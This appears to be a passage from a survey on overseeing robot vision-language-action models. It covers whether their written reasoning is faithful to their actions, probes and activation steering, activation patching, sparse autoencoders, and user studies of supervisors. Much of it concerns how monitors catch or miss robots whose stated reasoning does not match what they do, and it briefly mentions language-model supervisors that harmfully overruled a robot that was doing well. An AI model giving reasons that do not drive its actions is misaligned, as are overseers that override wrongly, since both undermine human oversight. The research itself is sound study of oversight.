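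Models also differed in other tests. According to Yu and colleagues, *VLADriveBench* found that reasoning shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another driving model, ORION. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the reasoning of the models it tested as "functionally decorative". In its tests, text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths as long as the model had images or a record of the car's recent motion.

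### Training for consistent reasoning

It is impractical to train a model directly on Foutter and colleagues' definition, because someone would have to keep overwriting its text and checking the result. They use a weaker test instead. A second network, Pinocchio, judges whether five pairs of items are consistent:

- the camera image and the description of the scene
- the description and the justification
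- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

The researchers trained Pinocchio on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a driving model with rewards for both an accurate path and favorable ratings from Pinocchio.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the outputs from Pinocchio's model passed all five checks. The figure was 27.7% before reinforcement learning and 43.4% after training on the path alone, so better driving and more consistent reasoning go together to some extent. A rival method that rewarded similarity to expert reasoning reached 57.5%. Pinocchio's model was more consistent than the one trained only on the path, but its path error was about 4% higher.

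The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of them (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is only about two scenes, though the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. Every model missed or mishandled nearly all the hazards.

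Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any blind spots it has would affect both. More fundamentally, a network could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness under their definition.

Tying a robot's actions to its written reasoning is also undesirable when the reasoning is wrong. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes a setting that strengthens or weakens the influence of a driving model's written reasoning without retraining, and adjusting it improved the planned paths. The best setting for driving may therefore be one where the reasoning explains less of what the car does.

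### Comparing the text with the movement

Software can also check the text against the movement while the robot works. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. People first judged the text alone and found a third of the texts unreliable, usually because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. The text was reliable in 61 of 75 cases about keeping a lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so ordinary driving might give different rates.

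The path did not follow the text in 26 of the 100 cases where the text was reliable. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that followed the text. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatched paths were harmless.

Yu and colleagues then had language models look for mismatches. The best results came from Claude Opus 5.5 when it was told where the path ran within its lane. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. When its flags were treated as warnings of danger, they caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. All these pairs had text that people had already judged reliable, but on the road nobody would have removed the unreliable third beforehand.

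A robot can also use a check to choose between movements. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a VLA that always wrote correct plans on familiar tasks but sometimes grasped the cream cheese when its plan named the soup. For each step of the plan, the paper's system generates ten possible series of movements and simulates where each would lead. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first series that passes.

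This check raised success to between 94% and 97% on familiar tasks, and it did up to 15% better than earlier methods when the robot had to combine known skills in new ways. The text now constrains the robot regardless of what the network would have done by itself, so the text is closer to a step in a symbolic plan. However, if the text names the wrong object, the check makes the robot more likely to pick up that object.

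The system also depends on good predictions. In these experiments, the robot worked in a simulator, and a copy of that simulator predicted the outcomes. A physical robot would need a learned model of what its movements do, or an accurate digital copy of the room. GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, and the system can only choose among ten candidates, which may all be poor.

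### Reasoning in images and hidden states

Some models reason in images or internal numbers instead of text. Trinh and colleagues mention CoT-VLA, which predicts future camera images before acting, and Fast-in-Slow, in which a slow reasoning network passes internal numbers to a fast network that acts. A person can look at a predicted image, as with the pictures π0.7 receives, but the image does not show the model's reasons and is hard to edit. People cannot interpret the internal numbers in Fast-in-Slow.

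Developers have practical reasons for giving up reasoning in text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that a sentence such as "pick up the cup" stays the same while the robot produces many chunks of movement, so it offers little guidance on what to do next. Words also convey exact shapes, distances and forces poorly. Predicted images contain more of this detail but take a lot of computation, and they often show where the robot should end up rather than how to move next.

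Their model instead produces up to two "continuous thoughts" before each series of 16 movements and compresses each one to 128 numbers. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network must predict the right movements from the same numbers. The thoughts therefore have to be useful to another network, which the researchers compare to sharing a language, but they don't have to be useful to a person.

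The new model's average success on subtasks was 40.4% higher than π0.5's on a two-armed robot and 26.3% higher on a mobile one. The hidden thoughts may account for only part of this gain, because the new model differed from π0.5 in several ways, and removing any of four components made it worse in simulation. The experiments on physical robots also didn't include a model that reasons in text, so they show that reasoning in numbers can work well but not that it works better than reasoning in words.

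The researchers got a limited view of these thoughts by plotting them. In one test, a person threw various objects in front of a robot that was supposed to pick up green socks. The plotted point stayed in roughly the same area until the socks appeared, then jumped to another. An overseer could tell from the plot that something had changed, but not what the network had concluded. Finding that out requires methods that probe a network's internal activity.

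### What the text lacks as a plan

Reasoning chains, like π0.7's subtasks, lack the preconditions and effects of a symbolic plan. Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 chains that DeepThinkVLA wrote while it worked. Nearly all of them named a relevant object and an action, but only 38% explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step. The developers say the chains mainly state the next subgoal. The chains contain no branches such as "if the grasp fails, try again".

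Unlike the medicine-bottle grammar, a chain of reasoning also cannot rule anything out. Writing "open the door" makes the robot more likely to open the door, but how much more likely depends on the model and the task.

A correction to a robot's chain of reasoning doesn't last, unlike a precondition added to a planning model. DeepThinkVLA writes a new chain before every ten movements, so Trinh and colleagues had to insert the correct one each time. An overseer who edited a single chain would influence ten small movements, and then the model might repeat its mistake.

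A robot's written reasoning is most useful as a statement of intent that people or software can compare with what the robot does. Even for that, an overseer needs test results for the particular model, because chains of reasoning that read equally well can have very different effects on the robot. Those results may also stop being valid when the developers retrain the model. In Foutter and colleagues' samples, reinforcement learning often changed how Alpamayo drove while its written reasons stayed the same.

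## Reading and steering a robot network from the inside

A VLA's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose a movement, but developers can also examine its computation. A VLA processes its inputs in layers. For each piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone who has the model can record all the activations while the robot works, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. In π0.5, the part that generates movements has 18 layers, each of which produces 1,024 activations for every piece of its input.

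The network's activations may contain information, such as that a cupboard door is open, that doesn't affect the robot's movement. An overseer usually needs to know whether the movement depends on the information, which is easy to confuse with whether the activations contain it.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that estimates a fact from activations. To build one for the height of the gripper, a developer records activations at many moments when the height is known and finds the weights that predict it best. If a layer had only two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula might be

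height in cm = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂

When the layer's output is (2, 1), the probe reads 10 cm. Real probes work the same way with many more numbers.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted such probes to π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. On recordings set aside for testing, the probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position. Most of these models receive the robot's position as an input, so this is not very surprising. Probes for the next movement, which would be more useful to an overseer, did clearly worse, especially on recordings from real robots.

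### Turning up "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for words inside the network instead. Part of each layer adds up fixed lists of numbers, called value vectors, in proportions that depend on the input:

output = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

The *w*s are the value vectors and the *f*s are their proportions. VLAs keep the final step of the language models they are built on, which turns a vector of this kind into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied that step to individual value vectors and listed the highest-scoring words. In the vision-language model underlying π0, for example, one vector's top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before it, although the robot model outputs only movements.

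To steer a robot, the researchers picked 10 or 20 vectors with words related to a concept such as "slow" and fixed their proportions at a high value while the model ran. They tested this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks in simulation. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. The effect size, which is the difference in averages divided by the spread of the results, ranged from −0.09 (practically no effect) to 1.42 (a very large one). These figures compare "fast" with "slow", so they don't show how much either changed the robot's normal behaviour.

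For the physical test, Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST on 75 recordings in which an arm carried a toy penguin at different heights and 120 in which it carried a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Over ten runs per setting, boosting the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and boosting the "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the usual movements were already high and fast for this robot. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering, and boosting random vectors had almost no effect.

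In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated what the steered model would have done at each moment. The test therefore showed that steering slowed the proposed movements, but not that a steered robot would still have delivered the seal. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

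### Keeping a probe's reading within limits

Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with the probe itself. Suppose the gripper in the two-number example has to stay at least 15 cm high and the probe reads 10. The smallest change that corrects the reading is

u = (15 − 10) × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (0.6, 0.8)

Adding this to (2, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), and the probe now reads 15. If the reading is already within the limits, the method changes nothing. *RoboIRS* (2026) also shifts activations in the direction of a probe's weights.

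Buurmeijer and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of three choices, using a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. In the first choice, gripping a mug by the rim would put one of the robot's fingers in the coffee.

| Preferred choice | No steering | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Steering with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
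| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The probes needed little data. The researchers fitted them to the 50 unsteered runs, and the robot took the handle in only seven of the runs with the mug. Steering added about 1% to the computing time.

But the formula guarantees only the probe's reading. The robot still gripped the rim in 26% of the steered runs, even though the method corrected the reading each time. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which is high for a mistake as dangerous as putting a fork in a blender. Buurmeijer and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety and could work alongside a filter on the robot's movements. Such a filter also worked well by itself for height limits in simulation. Steering is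 more useful for preferences like "hold it by the handle", which are hard to write as limits on movement.

A fixed amount of steering can also cause accidents. In an example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's normal path was too low to place a mug correctly. Constant steering raised the path so much that the robot hit the top of a microwave. The paper's method adjusts the steering strength while the robot moves.

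### Information that is present and information that is used

Activation patching tests whether a movement depends on particular activations. Suppose the cup robot runs twice in the same kitchen, first with the instruction "put the cup in the cupboard" and then with "put the cup on the shelf". During the second run, a developer replaces one layer's activations with those from the first run. If the arm now heads for the cupboard, the movement depends on something in that layer. If it still heads for the shelf, the robot is not using the patched-in activations to choose its destination, even if a probe can read "cupboard" from them.

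*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, first appeared March 2026) applies patching and probes to five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. It also includes ACT, a robot network that takes no instructions, for comparison. The experiments comprise more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation.

Probes on the late layers of all five VLAs identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, in over 99% of cases. The activations therefore differed between "do" and "do not", but π0.5 still did the task in 29 of 30 runs when the researchers told it not to.

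Grant and colleagues also use the 99% figure to locate a fault in π0.5, which often fails when objects are not in their usual places. In one benchmark, moving them cut its success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. Other researchers had blamed the network's image-processing part. Grant and colleagues argue that the link between instruction and scene is intact, because probes can read it, so the fault must arise later, in the part that generates movements.

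The figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because recognising the kind of instruction is easier than identifying the object it refers to, and gives no information about where the object is. A probe trained to read the goal itself from π0.5 was right 76.4% of the time at the best layer.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about where π0.5 uses the goal. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, the robot completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. They then added a single list of numbers, computed from runs with the real instruction, to the activations at layer 2 of the vision-language part. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 113 runs, compared with 139 with the real instruction and six with a random list of the same size. Similar edits worked on three of the other four VLAs.

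A first attempt at layers 9 and 13 had failed, although the probe read the goal most accurately at layer 13. By that point, the instruction had probably already reached the rest of the network. A developer who relied on the probe alone would have tried to correct the robot at the wrong layer.

The researchers also replaced activations in the last two layers of π0.5's movement-generating part with activations recorded during a different task. In simulation, the robot's movements then resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. The effect was weaker in some other models, at 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. On a real arm, π0.5 performed the recorded task in all 26 runs when the swap went one way and in 18 of 26 when it went the other. When the researchers moved the target object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and its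 gripper closed on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions rather than to objects. But this experiment comes close to playing back a recording, because in simulation, replacing both layers and reusing the same starting noise reproduced the recorded movement exactly. Without the replacement, the real robot reached for the moved object. The benchmark with moved objects is stronger evidence that π0.5 depends too much on familiar positions.

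### Sparse autoencoders and the trouble with averages

A probe can only find facts that someone thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations, needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of these features. In Grant and colleagues' versions, the dictionary has four or eight times as many features as the list has numbers, but only 64 can be active at once. Training minimises the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activations *h* and the rewritten ones *ĥ*.

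As the cup robot reaches for the door, its active features might include one that is usually active when the gripper is near a handle and another that is usually active when the arm moves left. People or programs still have to name the features, and the names can be misleading, as with the learned planning operators.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" and "bowl". Deleting a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the combinations they tested, depending on the model, probably because several features shared the same information. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movement, at least 40% of deletions cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. Deleting a feature to correct one behavior is therefore risky.

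The researchers also warn about averaging activations across positions. π0.5 generates 50 small movements at a time, and its activations have a separate position for each. Averaging them gives a developer less data to handle, but it mixes the moment of reaching with the moment of letting go. When the researchers replaced the original activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time with the positions kept separate and 3% with them averaged. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 80% and 7%.

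This doesn't apply to every model. GR00T and SmolVLA did about equally well either way, and X-VLA did better with averages (80%, compared with 51%). In smaller tests on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, most of the damage disappeared when the researchers added the autoencoder's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them. Adding rather than replacing may also explain why Buurmeijer and colleagues' steering works even though their probes read averages. They add the same shift to every position, which preserves the differences between positions.

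### Which words change the movement

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) examines how changes of wording affect π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, the researchers changed the instruction in five ways. They then patched activations from the original instruction back in, one layer at a time, to see where the change took effect.

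| Change to the instruction | Example for the cup robot | Effect on the predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" for "cup" | Small |
| More general word | "container" for "cup" | Small |
| Object not in the scene | "trumpet" for "cup" | Small |
| Reversed direction | "right" for "left" | Large, often the largest |
| No instruction | (empty) | Large |

A robot that gets an impossible instruction should stop or ask, but naming an absent object changed these models' predicted movements about as little as using a synonym did, which is a concern for oversight. π0.5's predictions changed somewhat more when the verb was changed, and GR00T's when the noun was changed.

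In GR00T, language had most of its effect in the first ten or so of the 32 layers in the movement-generating part. In π0.5, the effect was strongest in the earliest layers and in some later ones. Most of the layer-by-layer results come from attribution patching, which takes less computation because it estimates the effect of a replacement without carrying it out. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked selected layers with real replacements, the estimates matched closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the evidence for π0.5 is less secure. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated and measured effects had opposite signs.

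In GR00T, reversing a direction barely changed the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest effects on the robot's movements. An alarm that checked only for unusual activations could therefore miss a swap of left and right.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared each predicted movement with the original demonstration, without moving a robot. If an instruction was changed from "left" to "right", a model that correctly followed it would therefore count as further from the target. The results show that wording influences the predicted movement, but not that the models understand the wording.

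### What an operator could use

All these tools require access to the model's activations, so operators can use them only if a developer builds them in. None of these experiments tested the tools with operators. The middle column below therefore lists what a developer could plausibly provide.

| Oversight task | Operator, with a prepared tool | Developer only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Read an estimate of the grip or object the robot will choose | Fit the probe and test it on each robot |
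| Noticing an error | Receive an alarm when a probe predicts failure | Choose how sensitive the alarm is |
| Finding the cause | Apply a rule of thumb to what the robot does | Patch activations between a good run and a bad one |
| Correcting | Set a preference, such as holding mugs by the handle | Retrain the parts of the network involved |

A failure alarm may be the most practical of these. Grant and colleagues' probes predicted whether GR00T would succeed with 96.4% accuracy. But GR00T succeeded in about 84% of ordinary runs, so always predicting success would also be right most of the time. The alarm would also have to sound early enough for someone to stop the arm.

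Grant and colleagues suggest that a robot that moves confidently to the wrong place probably has a fault in its movement-generating part, and one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in its vision-language part. An operator could apply this rule just by watching the robot. But the rule comes largely from faults that the researchers introduced themselves, and a robot that misjudged an object's position from its camera images might also move confidently to the wrong place. Patching gives a firmer answer about the cause, but it needs a successful run that matches the failed one in almost every respect, which developers can arrange far more easily in a simulator than in a kitchen.

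Developers can also use knowledge of a network's parts to make lasting corrections. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, used 20 demonstrations of a task to rank π0's 144 attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions. They retrained only the 20 heads whose activations were most alike at moments that called for similar movements, along with some associated parts, adjusting about 79 million values instead of 1.8 billion. On a real arm, π0 then put a cube in a bowl in 85% of 40 trials, compared with 60% after ordinary retraining. With π0.5, the method did better than ordinary retraining on four of five tasks and slightly worse on the other. Changing fewer values may preserve more of the robot's other skills, but developers still have to test them.

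### No complete list

The cup robot's planner takes into account only what is listed in its three operators. Whether a cup is wet isn't listed, so the robot's owner can be certain that wetness doesn't affect the choice of steps. No tool described here can establish that about a neural network. A probe that fails to find wetness may have missed information stored in a form too complicated for a simple formula, and a probe that finds it doesn't show that the robot uses it. Patching can determine whether the robot does, but only for the layers and situations a developer tests.

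An autoencoder's dictionary looks more like a list, but most of its thousands of entries have no reliable name, and its reconstruction always leaves something out. Like a reasoning chain, it lacks preconditions and effects. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes newer methods that translate activations into ordinary language. An operator could read these sentences more easily than a list of features, but a developer would first have to check that changing the activations behind a sentence changes the robot's movement as the sentence implies.

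## Experiments with people who supervise robots

Other experiments, unlike those on probes and steering, had people watch robots fail, work out why and try to help. The results are relevant to a common argument for symbolic models, that people can oversee a robot better if they can read its plan.

Suppose the kitchen robot's screen shows `turn-over glass rack`, and the glass is full. The plan prevents a spill only if five premises hold:

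1. The person looks at the screen before the robot turns the glass over.
2. The person understands that the plan treats the glass as empty.
3. The person has time to step in.
4. The person knows better than the robot what is in the glass.
5. The person can stop or correct the robot, and does.

If each of the five premises held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the plan would prevent only about a third of the spills, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The argument also holds only if the robot follows the plan on the screen, which is doubtful for the subtasks and reasoning chains of many VLAs.

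### The person looks

Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave customers of a waiter robot a button that meant "something failed". The robot took orders and fetched items in a mock restaurant, and a language model chose each of its steps. When someone pressed the button, the model received the order and the list of completed steps and had to infer what had gone wrong, so the customer didn't have to explain the problem.

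The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials (55%) without the button and in 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Different people took part in the two experiments, 91 in the first and 133 in the second. The researchers counted interventions and also used questionnaires, in which average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale.

Pressing the button rescued eight deliveries, but this explains only part of the improvement, because the robot completed another 35 of the 50 trials (70%) without help, already more than in the first experiment. Customers pressed the button only eight times, which implies that nobody pressed it in the seven trials that failed. Some people hadn't noticed the failure, and children in particular tended not to press the button. Nearly half of the 15 errors therefore went unreported, even though participants were watching the robot closely and could report an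 error with a single press. Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer errors when they have other things to do.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a neural network to decide when an exploring robot should alert its supervisor. The network receives recent data on the robot's movement and progress and the obstacles around it. During training, it also learns to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

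The training program scores each decision. The robot gains a point when it explores new ground and loses one when it doesn't. If it asks for help and the person's intervention leads to progress, the reward is

r = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the additional area explored. For any positive Δ, this comes to between 6 and 11 points, so a useful request counts for much more than a moment of ordinary progress. A request costs a point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot then makes progress alone.

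The formula counts all progress after a request as a result of the request, including any that the robot would have made without help. To check for this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

They then tested the alerts with Spot, a four-legged robot, and 20 people, most of them novices. Each person supervised three ten-minute sessions and could guide Spot by placing waypoints on a map. As a second task, the participants checked the labels Spot gave to objects in its camera images. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when Spot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten. In the third, the trained network triggered the alerts.

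| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored significantly more ground with the network than in either of the other sessions, and the supervisors reported less work. The differences in trust were not significant. People said the alerts were most useful when they were busy with the labels.

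Alerts like these make constant watching less important, but they also make supervisors dependent on what the network flags. The network learned to recognise a lack of progress, so it would probably not flag a robot that turns over a full glass without difficulty. A supervisor who waits for alerts might miss the spill. The experiment did not measure how many problems occurred without an alert.

### The person understands

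The display on the medicine-bottle robot helped students predict what the robot would do when it was working properly. A person who has to help a stopped robot also needs to know why it stopped.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what such people need to know. In their simulation, a one-armed robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden or too far away, or a fault in the robot's software. The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help, assuming they weren't novices.

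The remaining 70 people were in five groups of 13 to 15. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without an explanation and then another twelve with the kind of explanation assigned to their group:

| Group | Explanation when the object is hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | (none) |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the object because something hides it |
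| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something hides it |

For each failure, participants identified the cause and suggested a remedy. The researchers measured how much each person's score improved between the two rounds. People who received context improved more at identifying causes than people who received no explanation (p = 0.0012) or an explanation without context (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing remedies than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007). History helped with both tasks compared with no explanation. Context and history together were the most useful overall, especially for faults inside the robot, which were not visible in the pictures.

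These results suggest that a list of steps is not enough to explain a failure. If the cup robot marks `pick-up cup table` as failed, the list shows the failed action and the history, but not that a cereal box is in front of the cup. To report the box, the robot needs information from its perception system, which is often a neural network.

Part of the benefit of context is unsurprising, because someone who reads that the object is hidden has already been told most of the diagnosis. The improvement in choosing remedies is more informative, but participants did not carry the remedies out, so the experiment measured only their understanding.

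In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations. People identified causes about as well with these as with the handwritten ones, but their advantage in choosing remedies, compared with people who had no explanations, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). In earlier tests, versions of this network produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average. They sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one too close to its neighbours. Das and colleagues don't report separately how people did when an explanation was wrong.

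#### A behaviour tree that checks its assumptions

An ordinary behaviour tree records which action failed but not why. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, added assumption checkers, which are nodes that test whether the conditions for an action actually hold. A tree for the cup robot might include these checks:

```
Retry up to three times
  Check throughout: is the camera sending new images?
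  Action: look for the cup
  Check afterwards: did the camera find a cup?
  Check beforehand: is the cup within reach?
  Action: pick up the cup
  Check afterwards: is the gripper holding something?
```

The checks before and after an action resemble the preconditions and effects of a PDDL operator. A planner uses preconditions and effects to predict what will be true, whereas these nodes check whether it is true while the robot works. If the cup is out of reach, the robot can report this before it tries to pick the cup up. With an ordinary tree, the robot would report only that `pick up the cup` had failed.

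To compare the two kinds of explanation, LeMasurier and colleagues filmed a real robot that had to move a screw from a bin to a caddy, a tray for machine parts. An experimenter interfered by emptying or moving the bin or by putting the caddy out of reach. The robot then either said only that it could not complete its task, named the failed subgoal and action after failing, or named the violated assumption before failing, along with the subgoal it would therefore not achieve.

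Each of 186 people online watched three videos, with a different failure and a different explanation in each, and chose the cause from a list. These are the shares of correct answers:

| What went wrong | Failure announced only | Explained afterwards | Explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
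| All three failures | 39% | 45% | 73% |

The robot's explanation afterwards misled many people about the empty bin. The robot correctly reported that it had been unable to detect a screw, but it didn't say that the bin was empty. Of the viewers who heard this explanation, 52% concluded that the bin contained screws the robot couldn't see, compared with 5% of those who heard only that the task had failed.

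People also became more confident in their diagnosis with each increase in explanation (averaging 5.2, 5.7 and 6.0 out of 7) and trusted the robot more (3.7, 4.1 and 4.5). The explanation afterwards raised both, but it improved diagnosis by only about six percentage points overall, and not at all when someone had moved the bin.

Explaining in advance clearly worked best, but the experiment can't show that the timing was the reason, because only the earlier explanations gave the cause of the problem. A robot that tried to place the screw, failed and then reported that the caddy was too far away might have helped people just as much. The researchers had also inserted the checks by hand, so the tree would have no check for a problem that nobody anticipated, and the robot could name only the action that failed.

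#### Explanations that take too much attention

Das's and LeMasurier's participants only had to study the failure. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who also had a task of their own. In the computer game Minecraft, a person builds a house while a software partner gathers materials. The partner uses two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. One infers what the person is doing, and the other chooses the partner's next action.

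First, 48 people watched games with no explanation, with a short phrase about the partner's decisions, or with the complete trees. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes to ask questions. The explanations improved people's understanding of the partner but not their knowledge of what was happening in the game, which they could already see on the screen.

In a second experiment, people played the game themselves. Novices did better with explanations, but the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations, apparently because reading them distracted them more than it helped. The experiment measured team performance, not whether anyone caught an error. Still, two trees with four outcomes each were already distracting, and the planning model of a useful household robot would be far larger.

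### The person has time

None of these experiments made a late reaction dangerous. The closest measurement of reaction time is how long the Spot robot took to get going again after an alert, which includes the time the supervisor took to respond. It averaged 11 seconds after alerts from the trained network and 14 seconds after alerts from the fixed rule, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). An 11-second delay does little harm when a robot is standing still in front of an obstacle, but an inattentive safety driver, like the one in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, has much less time to react.

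A warning in advance should give people more time, and LeMasurier's viewers rated its timing as more appropriate (5.5 out of 7) than the timing of an explanation afterwards (4.4). But they also rated the timing of the later explanation significantly higher than that of a bare announcement of failure (3.8), although the robot gave both at the same point. The ratings apparently reflect how much people liked the explanation as well as when it came, and they don't show that anyone could have intervened sooner.

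### The person knows better

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) measured whether intervening helps. Participants supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The screen showed a map, the robot's camera images and its planned path. People could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The simulator then calculated how much ground the robot would cover as a result. Data from this experiment were later used to train the network that alerted Spot's supervisors.

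The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five with substantial experience. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The experienced operators tended to wait, because the robot could often free itself. They also pointed it away from where it had got stuck, whereas less experienced people sometimes sent it back into the same narrow tunnel.

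The robot covered significantly more ground after an experienced or intermediate operator intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions produced no significant improvement (p = 0.13), and some novices made the robot's performance worse. Yet novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. These ratings come from the 19 of the 27 participants who completed the questions.

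In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until late in the run, when it reached a junction and chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The screen showed the planned path, but to recognise the mistake, participants also had to remember where the robot had been and wait until it made the wrong choice. Many had already used their only intervention by then.

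These results are exploratory. The study had only five experienced operators, and its statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four tunnels as independent results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the results fit what happened when language models supervised MolmoAct, where some capable models did harm by overruling a robot that was doing well. A readable plan gives an unskilled supervisor more chances to object, and some of those objections will be wrong.

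A person in a kitchen may have a different advantage from an expert in a tunnel. They know they have just filled the glass, and they don't need experience with robots to know it. The premise is therefore stronger when the error is a false fact about the person's own surroundings than when it concerns how the robot should move.

### The person can act

In model reconciliation, a robot and a person find out where their beliefs about the world differ. Planning researchers first used the term for explanations that compare the robot's model with a model of the person's beliefs. Such methods often assume that the robot already has a complete model of the person's beliefs, which is unrealistic in a home. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead work out the difference from the person's question.

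Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It has a list of object types it knows, a record of the objects it has currently located, and a set of actions with PDDL preconditions. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model goes through these records in order:

1. If the object isn't among the known types, the robot explains that it doesn't know it.
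2. If the action is already available, the robot explains that it can do it after all.
3. If the robot hasn't located the object, it explains that it can't see one.
4. If a precondition blocks the action, the robot names it. Otherwise, it explains that it has not learned the action.

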